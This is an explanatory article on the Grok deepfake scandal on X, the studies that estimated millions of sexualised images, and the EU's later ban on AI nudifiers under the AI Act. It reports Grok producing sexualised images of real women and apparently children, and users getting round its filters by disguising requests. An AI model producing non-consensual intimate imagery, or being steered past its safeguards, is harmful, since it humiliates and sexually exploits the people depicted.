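# The Grok deepfake scandal and the European Union's ban on AI nudifier apps

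## Background: Grok, nudifier apps and how the EU makes AI law

The Grok deepfake scandal began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make very large numbers of sexualised images from photographs of real women and minors. On 11 March 2026, members of the European Parliament agreed to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and the ban has applied throughout the European Union since 2 December 2026. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and was added through a bill that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had originally drafted to simplify the Act and delay some of its deadlines.

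### Nudifiers before Grok

A nudifier is an AI tool that makes a clothed person in a photograph appear naked or sexually exposed. The user supplies an ordinary picture, often one copied from social media, and an image model replaces the clothes with an invented but plausible body. The face stays the same, so anyone who knows the person will recognise them.

Nudifier tools were on sale for years before Grok could do anything similar. ClothOff, a website that charges for each picture, belongs to a company registered in the British Virgin Islands that owned at least ten similar services by July 2025. In 2023, boys in a town in southern Spain used it to make fake nudes of at least 20 local girls aged 11 to 17. MrDeepFakes, a site for publishing pornographic deepfakes, ran from 2018 until May 2025 and had about 12 million monthly users in November 2023. Its forum also let members pay one another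 for custom videos.

The law and the research use different categories. Non-consensual intimate material means realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's consent. A 2011 EU law, Directive 2011/93/EU, separately defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and its definition includes realistic synthetic images. Researchers who measured Grok's output counted sexualised images, a wider category that includes pictures of people in bikinis. A figure for sexualised images therefore doesn't show, on its own, how much of the material the ban would cover.

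### Grok and "Spicy" mode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI first offered it to selected users of X in November 2023 and gave free users limited access in December 2024. In March 2025 xAI added photo editing, which let users upload a picture, describe a change and get back an altered version. Many image programs can do this, and the results are nearly always harmless, but a nudifier needs no other ability. Whether a photo editor will undress people depends on whether its maker has trained it to refuse such requests or set filters to block them.

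On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes images and short videos. It was a paid product at first. TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* gave the price as $30 or $35 a month, depending on the subscription, for clips of about six seconds with sound. Users animating a picture that the tool had generated could choose among four options, one of them called "Spicy", according to a coalition letter from the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asking for an investigation. The letter also quoted a since-deleted post in which an xAI employee wrote that the mode "can do nudity".

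Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, tried it within a day of the launch and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for anything explicit. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, called the result misogyny "by design" in the BBC's *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*. She argued that selling a mode for sexual content and letting it run on a real woman's likeness is a choice the company makes.

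In August 2025, however, spicy mode was not quite a nudifier, because Grok did not offer it for photographs that users had uploaded (EPIC, 2025). It could still produce nude images resembling particular people. Celebrities were most obviously at risk, since an image model is likely to have learned their faces in training, while private people had some protection as long as the mode excluded uploads. EPIC, an American privacy group, and 13 other organisations urged the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate xAI four months before the events on X, so xAI had public warning that its image tools could produce sexual likenesses of real people.

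Grok's presence on X matters as much as what it can generate, because people can use it there in public. Someone who uses ClothOff has to find the site, upload a photograph, pay, and receive a file in private. Spreading the picture takes a further step on another service. Grok's own website and apps are similarly private, but on X people can also mention Grok in a reply to somebody else's post, and it answers in the same thread. If they request an altered photograph, the result can appear directly under the original, where the person pictured may see it and strangers can read the request and try it themselves.

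Because the image tool is built into a social network, the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies alongside the AI Act, which covers the tool itself. The DSA requires "very large online platforms" to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. X is one of these platforms, and the Commission supervises it directly. A stand-alone nudifier site with a modest audience would not be subject to the rules for very large platforms.

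### The AI Act at the end of 2025

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. It applies to companies inside and outside the EU if they put an AI system on the EU market or into service there. Their duties increase with the system's risk, which the European Commission divides into four levels.

Most AI systems, such as spam filters and video games, carry minimal or no risk, and the Act adds no rules for them. The next level covers systems with a transparency risk. Chatbot users should know that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes should be labelled. High-risk systems are those used where a mistake could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights, for example in marking exams, sorting job applications, deciding on loans or weighing evidence for the police. Their makers must assess risks, keep logs, write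 detailed documentation and provide for human oversight. The top level consists of practices that Article 5 of the Act bans.

Separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind many chatbots and image tools, began to apply in August 2025. The strictest are for models that could pose "systemic risks". According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act presumes such risks when training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of total computation. The makers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

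At the end of 2025 Article 5 contained eight prohibited practices, all of them in application since 2 February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception by AI
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime, on the basis of profiling alone
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
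- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- real-time facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions

The list did not mention sexual imagery. The high-risk uses, which concerned fields such as employment, education, credit and policing, did not include making images either. The closest provision was a duty to label deepfakes, which was not due to apply until August 2026. A label tells viewers that a picture is artificial, but it does not stop anyone from making the picture, and it does little to help a person whose classmates are passing round a fake nude.

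Article 5 typically forbids three acts: placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. The later ban has the same structure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 5* sets out the text with its definitions. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or for the supplier's own purposes.

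Responsibility for these acts depends on two defined terms, "provider" and "deployer". A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under their own name or brand. The definition covers free systems, such as free chatbots, as well as paid ones. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the Commission's example, a firm that develops a CV-screening program is the provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is the deployer.

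xAI was the provider of Grok. An advertising agency that made pictures with Grok for a client would be a deployer. A man who asks Grok for a fake nude of a colleague for his own amusement appears, from the wording of the definition, to be neither. The AI Act regulates products and professional users, so his conduct is left to criminal law. Any ban in Article 5 would therefore apply mainly to the companies that make and supply the tools.

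### The omnibus as first proposed

On 19 November 2025, some weeks before the scandal, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the EU, an omnibus is a bill that makes many amendments at once. This bill was part of a wider package meant to cut the cost of complying with the EU's digital laws, and the Commission estimated that the bill would save businesses and public administrations between €297 million and €433 million.

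Its main purpose was to delay the high-risk rules, most of which were to apply from 2 August 2026, because preparations had fallen behind. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards for complying with the rules. Using the standards is voluntary, but a company that follows them is presumed to have obeyed the law, so without them firms were unsure what would be enough to comply. Some member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

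The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other guidance. Once the Commission confirmed that enough was available, companies would have six months to comply for sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and twelve months for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules would apply by 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and by 2 August 2028 for the products, even if the standards and guidance were not ready.

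The bill would also have replaced companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage such training. It extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. It gave providers of generative AI already on the market before August 2026 six more months to mark their output as artificial in machine-readable form.

One proposal does apply to Grok, though the Commission named no company. The Commission wanted its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against certain systems, to take over supervision of two groups of AI systems from national authorities. The first was systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The second was systems embedded in a very large online platform, where the Commission wanted to keep its work under the AI Act consistent with its work under the DSA. Grok fits both descriptions because it runs on xAI's own models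 and is embedded in X, a very large online platform. The Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would require the equivalent of 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving people internally.

The bill contained no ban on nudifiers, and none of the amendments to the AI Act described in its explanatory memorandum changes Article 5. The Commission called its changes "technical in nature" and said that they did not affect which AI systems the Act regulated. For those reasons it did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of costs and alternatives that usually accompanies a major proposal. Members of Parliament later added a new prohibition, which the Commission had not considered when preparing the bill.

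The omnibus was nonetheless a convenient way to pass a nudifier ban. It already amended the AI Act, and Parliament and the national governments both had reason to finish it quickly. Unless it became law before 2 August 2026, the high-risk rules would start to apply on the original date, with the standards still missing. A ban added to the bill would move on the same schedule, while a separate proposal would have had to start from the beginning.

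### From proposal to applicable law

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU jointly adopt most EU laws, according to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Voters elect the members of Parliament (MEPs), and the Council represents the governments of the member states. Usually only the Commission can propose a law, but Parliament and the Council can both amend the proposal, and it cannot become law until they agree on the same text. They can therefore add a ban that the Commission did not propose.

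Parliament's work on a bill begins in committee. The omnibus went to two committees: IMCO, which deals with the single market and consumer protection, and LIBE, which deals with civil liberties and home affairs. Each committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who steers the bill and drafts Parliament's changes. The rapporteurs for the omnibus were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs, who follow the bill for them and may join the negotiating team.

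The committees' text then goes to the plenary, the full Parliament. The plenary adopted its position on the omnibus on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, and sent the bill back to the committees for negotiation with the Council. The agreement of 11 March came before that vote. It indicated the position MEPs were likely to take but was not binding outside Parliament.

The Council separately prepares a negotiating mandate, the position that its negotiators will defend. National experts go through the technical detail in a working party, and the member states' ambassadors to the EU take up the politically sensitive points in a committee known as Coreper. The Council adopted its mandate for the omnibus on 13 March 2026.

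Once Parliament and the Council have settled their positions, they negotiate in informal meetings called trilogues, in which the Commission also takes part. The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the member states. A trilogue cannot make law, so Parliament and the Council must each formally adopt the agreed text. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, dates the trilogue agreement on the bill to 7 May 2026 and Parliament's approval of it to 16 June.

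The EU then publishes the law in its Official Journal, and the law enters into force on a date set in its text. The omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline for the high-risk rules. Some provisions may apply later, which gives companies time to change their products and authorities time to prepare. The ban on nudifiers applied from 2 December 2026.

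## What Grok produced on X, and how it was measured

In December 2025, users could have Grok alter a photograph publicly, by mentioning the @Grok account in a thread on X, or privately, through Grok's website, its app or a Grok tab inside X. This description comes from *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings from an investigation under Canada's privacy law. Nearly all the estimates of scale cover only the @Grok account, and xAI's first restriction on who could make images also applied only to that account.

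### From the edit button to the surge

The @Grok account had been able to make images since March 2025 and to edit them since about April. In the summer xAI switched to Grok Imagine, which kept a person's face closer to the original after an edit. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Users of the mobile app had already had a similar function since at least April, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), but they had to press and hold a picture to find it.

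Musk advertised the feature on 25 December with a video of a user adding two children to a photograph of a couple. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that X did not notify people when someone edited their pictures and gave them no way to opt out. The early complaints it covered came mostly from artists, some of whom swore to stop uploading their work.

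This button can't fully explain the flood of images, although many accounts of the scandal start with it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), for instance, links the flood to the launch of "one-click" editing. But the button sent users to Grok's website, where the results were private, while researchers later counted public posts by @Grok. The timing doesn't quite fit either. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an analysis for The New York Times, found that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, although the button was there for most of that time. In the next nine days, @Grok posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. The button may have reminded people that Grok could edit photographs, but most of the public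 images came a week later.

Users asked Grok for these images in public, so anyone reading a thread could see a request, see that it had worked, and repeat it under another photograph. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, a running timeline for the news site Futurism, reports that a growing number of users got revealing pictures from Grok from 20 December, and that the trend took off between 28 and 31 December.

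To write *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris-based non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person who called on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for an image.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to these posts. The daily counts are consistent with that, but Musk may have been joining a joke that was already spreading fast.

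### The image of two girls

On 28 December, @Grok posted a picture of two young girls in sexualised clothing at a user's request. X later suspended the account responsible, according to The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*. The picture became widely known through a text from Grok that put the girls' ages at 12 to 16, called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing it.

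A user had asked the chatbot to write a heartfelt apology, as Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* pointed out, but many news outlets reported this text as an apology or an admission. A language model will usually produce an apology on request, whatever its maker thinks, so the text is poor evidence of what xAI knew or was doing. Its date is also uncertain. The Canadian findings give 28 December, but The Daily Beast gives 31 December, which fits better with a text that looks back on "an incident on Dec 28".

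xAI itself was silent. By 2 January there was no official acknowledgement in the feeds of xAI, Musk or X's safety team, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). The companies later told the Canadian investigators that they had begun looking into the problem on 28 December, and that X had started its crisis protocol the same day. It took them more than ten days to introduce the main technical restrictions.

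### Two people in the pictures

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) tells the story of Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, she posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and she assumed the chatbot would refuse. Soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X. When she protested on X, other users asked Grok for even more explicit versions. She described "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine".

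A 23-year-old student who asked to go by the name Maddie had a similar experience on New Year's Day. She had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and a second had it make the bikini more revealing. Maddie and her friends reported the images to X and got no response, she said in *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Star. She also reported another post by one of the two users, and X answered that it had found no violation of its rules. The images of her were still online when the report came out.

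Neither woman had interacted with Grok before. Each had only posted an ordinary photograph on X, and they found out because the requests and results were public. Someone whose picture was processed on the private website might never know.

### From jokes to restrictions

Musk first responded to the controversy on 2 January, when he posted laugh-cry emojis in response to Grok's pictures of famous people in bikinis. When Reuters asked xAI about reports of sexualised images of children, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies". It gave Gizmodo the same reply. At some point X disabled the media tab on Grok's profile, which had collected the pictures in one place. This made them harder to browse but didn't stop people from making more.

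The tone changed on 3 January, when Musk warned that users who made illegal material with Grok would face the same penalties as if they had uploaded it. X's safety team repeated the warning and said that it removes illegal material, suspends accounts and works with the police. It held users responsible and announced no change to Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). By then, authorities in several countries were demanding explanations.

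X and xAI later told the Canadian investigators that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards by disguising what they wanted. Some users probably did, but Reuters had found Grok carrying out plainly worded requests, so disguise cannot account for everything Grok produced.

xAI dates the first restriction to 8 January, although many outlets date it to the 9th. From then on, @Grok made or edited images only for paying subscribers and told everybody else to subscribe. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app remained free. The Verge found that free users of X could also still edit pictures through the edit button, the Grok tab, the website and the app. Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* observed that images made in these ways stayed out of the public feed. The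 restriction therefore made it harder to humiliate people publicly, but anyone could still make a sexualised picture of a colleague for free.

xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had done something more on 8 January, which was to stop @Grok from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. There is some independent support for this. In AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of @Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X announced its larger package only on the 14th, so much of the fall must have come earlier.

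That announcement had three parts:

- Nobody, including paying subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis.
- All image-making through the Grok account remained limited to subscribers.
- X and xAI would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal.

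The German broadcaster DW quoted X's statement on the first point, and TechSpot (2026) reported the limit to subscribers. The geographical block applied only where local law forbade such pictures. *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) reported on the same day that Grok on X had stopped carrying out requests to undress people, and that the change was understood to cover users in the EU and the UK.

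After the announcement, tests found that @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* recounted how a reporter at The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and got Grok to undress him in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X. The website did not require an account.

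xAI told the Canadian investigators that on 14 January it had extended the @Grok block to the tab, the app and the website. Yet Harrison Dupré's timeline lists reports of 15 January by Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge that the app and website still made photorealistic nudes of real people, and a week later Conger and colleagues wrote that the restrictions did not extend to either of them. Perhaps xAI had introduced filters that worked badly. Reporters were still getting sexualised images in early February, as told in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

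X told the Canadian investigators in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that it was unclear what total had halved, so nobody could work out how many images remained.

### The first counts

In one of the earliest counts, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to @Grok at midday US Eastern Time on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put people in photographs into bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Grok fully carried out at least 21 of the requests and partly carried out seven more. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale.

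Indicator, an online publication, reported that Copyleaks, which makes software to detect AI content, had estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. That was the rate in the stream of images Copyleaks observed, which may not have included everything @Grok posted.

Besides the 50,000 mentions, Bouchaud of AI Forensics gathered 20,000 images that @Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. One of Google's Gemini models then classified each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent sex and age, and whether the person was in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. By this measure, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions.

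Only 6% of the pictures showed public figures whom the model recognised. Most of the rest were probably of ordinary users or minor influencers. Bouchaud did not estimate a total, and warned that the findings might not hold beyond the images collected.

### The 6,700 figure

Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, analysed the images that @Grok posted during 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or some 160,000 over the day. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported the result on 7 January. The number has circulated in several versions.

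Other sources changed the figure or its details when they repeated it. Indicator gave 6,700 as the total for the 24 hours. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, counted requests instead of images. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the 24 hours to late December.

Conger and colleagues later estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or roughly 8,300 an hour. This confirms that the plausible figure is 6,700 an hour, not 6,700 a day. If the daily figure were right, their estimate would be about thirty times too high.

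Oh also found that the other five leading websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour. Bloomberg's wording is unclear on whether that figure is for each site or for all five together. Grok produced about 17 times as many images as the five combined if the figure is per site, and about 85 times as many if it is the combined total.

### The two large estimates

Both of the best-known totals came out on 22 January. Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, which showed that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January. They then analysed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, using one AI model to find images that contained women and another to identify sexual images. The journalists checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts were probably sexualised images of women, which would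 be about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images. They called this a conservative estimate.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, studied a period that began two days earlier, on 29 December, and also ended on 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from that period and used AI to help classify them. It defined sexualised images broadly, as those showing somebody in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

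The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced the CCDH's results, from which anyone can follow the calculation. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 0.64975, or about 65%

The CCDH took the total number of images in the period to be about 4.6 million. Its published results imply a more exact total of roughly 4,621,300:

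0.64975 × 4,621,300 ≈ 3,002,700

This is the source of the "3 million", and dividing it by the number of minutes in 11 days gives the CCDH's rate of 190 a minute. The figure for children comes from the same method. The sample of 20,000 contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, or 0.505%, and 0.505% of the total is about 23,300.

The 3 million estimate is more certain than the estimate for children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X. If the sample was truly random, the sampling error in the 3 million figure would usually be no more than about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children is based on just 101 pictures, so the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 due to sampling error alone. Classification mistakes add further uncertainty, since mistaking ten teenagers for adults, or ten adults for teenagers, would shift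 the estimate by about 2,300.

### Why the totals differ

| Count | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No total |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
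| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men and children | 65% | 3 million |

Most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes from whom the two groups counted. Conger and colleagues counted only women, while the CCDH also included men and children. Almost two million of the CCDH's three million images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The CCDH's two extra days make little difference, because @Grok was posting far fewer images before 31 December.

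The shares agree even more closely. Women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all the images in Bouchaud's collection (81% of 53%). The CCDH's figure for women, just under two million out of 4.6 million, is also about 43%. Conger and colleagues found at least 41%. The three groups used different samples and definitions and partly different periods, so such close agreement is partly luck. Still, it is good evidence that around two in five of the pictures @Grok posted at the turn of the year were of women in little clothing or sexual poses.

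Oh's 85% figure is the outlier. The single day it covers may have been unusual, or "sexually suggestive" may have been a wider category than the others used. Bloomberg published too little about the method to tell.

Conger and colleagues also compared Grok with MrDeepFakes, a defunct site that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the rate they estimated, @Grok posted 43,000 sexualised images of women in a little over five hours. This compares volume, not severity, because a picture of somebody in a bikini is usually much less explicit than a pornographic video.

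### What the counts leave out

These totals don't measure the number of victims, because one photograph could lead to many edits and the same woman may be counted many times. They also don't establish that the people pictured had not consented. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, and Musk was apparently happy to be shown in a bikini. The Journal, an Irish news site, pointed out that the CCDH's report did not specify how many of the images lacked consent.

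But the counts miss everything that people made privately in the Grok tab, on the website or in the app. This material may have been worse, since AI Forensics reported that the website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The amount is unknown. When the Canadian investigators asked xAI for a breakdown of harmful images from the website and app, the company said it had no reliable way to produce one.

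X provided one figure of its own, saying that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts that it identified as CSAM or non-consensual intimate material after reports from users in Canada. This figure can't be used to check the estimates of millions, because it covers only posts that users in Canada reported and X judged to break its rules. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the exact volume, but concluded that such images had been on the companies' platforms, which neither company denied.

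### Images of children

The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children includes pictures of children in swimwear or underwear. It is often wrongly repeated as a count of CSAM. The CCDH's software did not apply the legal definition of CSAM, so some of the 23,000 may well meet it, but the study can't show how many.

Age was also hard to establish, since the researchers knew only how old people looked. Gemini classified 2% of the images in Bouchaud's collection, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, though 18-year-olds are legally adults. Most of these images were not sexualised. Bouchaud reviewed them by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. The report expressly made no legal assessment. Some images in the collection showed children under five, whose age was in little doubt.

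A viewer also cannot always tell from a picture how old the person was in the original. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, is now an adult, but she said that users had undressed her in a photograph taken when she was 14, according to Harrison Dupré.

Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Even if true, this did not refute the studies' findings, because they had mostly counted children in scanty clothing.

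The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child sexual abuse material online, reported in early January that it had found what it judged to be criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13, which appeared to have come from Grok, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The charity did not estimate how many more such images there were.

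## From the scandal to the agreement of 11 March 2026, and on to law

Most politicians in Brussels first reacted to Grok's images by asking the Commission to act against X under existing law. Over the next ten weeks, more and more of them asked for a new law against the tools themselves. The two demands differ because a picture can be illegal even when the program that made it is legal to sell.

### The calls in January

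The Commission first responded on Monday 5 January, in the middle of the surge. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the images illegal and said that "this has no place in Europe", according to *European Commission "takes very seriously" sexual 'deepfakes' of minors*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. Three days later the liberal group Renew Europe wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to demand immediate action.

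The Slovak Renew MEP Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová already wanted a ban, saying that nudifiers and AI-generated child pornography "should be banned in Europe. Full stop". But she also thought the Commission had the means to intervene and could open formal proceedings at once, as Rolland-Calligaro (2026) reported for the group in *Grok's AI porn must stop*. Von der Leyen warned technology companies in an interview with several European media outlets: "If they don't act, we will", as Jochecová (2026) reported in *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of sexualised AI deepfakes*. Either a tougher investigation of X or a new law would have fulfilled that warning.

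The campaign for a ban became organised on 15 January, when 57 MEPs led by Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, jointly asked the Commission to clarify whether the AI Act's prohibited practices already covered nudifiers, and to ban these tools from the EU. CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy* lists signatories from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats, Renew, the Greens and The Left. The MEPs argued that the DSA was not enough because it regulates how platforms behave but leaves the harmful systems available. Van Sparrentak added that enforcement after the harm has happened cannot deal with abuse on this scale.

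Fifty-seven members are only about 8% of the Parliament, too few to pass anything. Their appeal mattered more for its breadth, since the five groups they came from hold well over half the seats. They also had a procedural argument, because the Commission is supposed to review the list of prohibited practices every year and had missed its first deadline in August 2025, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) pointed out.

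Other letters from the same days are easy to confuse with this one. On 19 January, 54 MEPs from the same five groups wrote to von der Leyen about the dangers of X in general, as Agence Europe's *54 MEPs call for European social media as an alternative to X* reports. An Irish letter of 16 January to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was also mainly about X. The copy in the Labour Party's *Letter to the Commission X ban* (2026) argues that some of Grok's output amounted to child sexual abuse material.

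Virkkunen told the January plenary in Strasbourg that the Commission was considering an explicit ban under the AI Act, according to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*. Cifrová Ostrihoňová asked whether existing legislation covered the apps or whether the EU needed to go further, and answered, "I think we do", according to *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

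Parliament was just starting work on the omnibus at the time. It announced the bill in plenary on 19 January, and the two committees appointed Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as rapporteurs on 21 January, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*.

### Parliament's first draft left the ban out

Kokalari and McNamara did not include a ban in their draft of Parliament's position. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported that other groups then considered adding one by amendment, and that the Commission had hinted the omnibus might be a good moment to act. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, the draft contained only the points the two rapporteurs had managed to agree on, so the omission doesn't show that either of them opposed a ban. Several shadow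 rapporteurs published their own amendments in February.

The groups disagreed mainly about how far a ban would reach. Members on the left wanted an explicit prohibition, which they thought would protect people better than a patchwork of national laws. Centrists and liberals feared that a loosely drafted ban would also cover general-purpose models, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces tension over potential ban on AI 'pornification'*. Their fear was reasonable, because a ban on every system able to make such pictures would include ordinary image models that nobody in Parliament was trying to remove.

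### Four governments force the Council's hand

National governments moved faster. The Spanish government says it proposed a ban in January in response to the Grok images, and that France supported the proposal (La Moncloa, *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes*, 2026). A Council working paper dated 11 February contained a proposal from each country to add a paragraph to Article 5 banning AI systems intended to make sexually explicit or nude images in violation of a person's dignity, sexual integrity or consent. The French version also mentioned child sexual abuse material.

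Stieffatre's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI* linked the proposals to the outcry over Grok and noted that both governments were already taking a hard line on social media. French investigators had searched X's Paris office on 3 February, and Spain was planning to keep under-16s off social networks.

Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, circulated a second draft of the Council's position on 18 February and gave the other governments until 26 February to comment. The General Secretariat of the Council (2026) collected replies from 21 of them. Belgium supported the aim of what it called "the Spanish proposal" but did not want it to delay the omnibus. It was waiting for the Council's lawyers to examine whether the proposal could be included. Ireland supported a ban covering both intimate images and child sexual abuse material, provided it was drafted carefully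 to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia was also in favour but warned against duplicating EU laws that already dealt with the problem.

Finland opposed the new prohibitions because of their timing, an objection that did not depend on any view of nudifiers. It argued that they would complicate the negotiations and delay adoption of the omnibus until closer to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start, leaving companies little notice of which rules they had to follow.

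But the same deadline made it risky to ignore governments that insisted on a ban. On 10 March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that the Council had added a ban at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the file (*AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position*). Agence Europe also reported that the presidency's final draft included the ban, and that Germany and Slovakia supported the French and Spanish position (*Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*).

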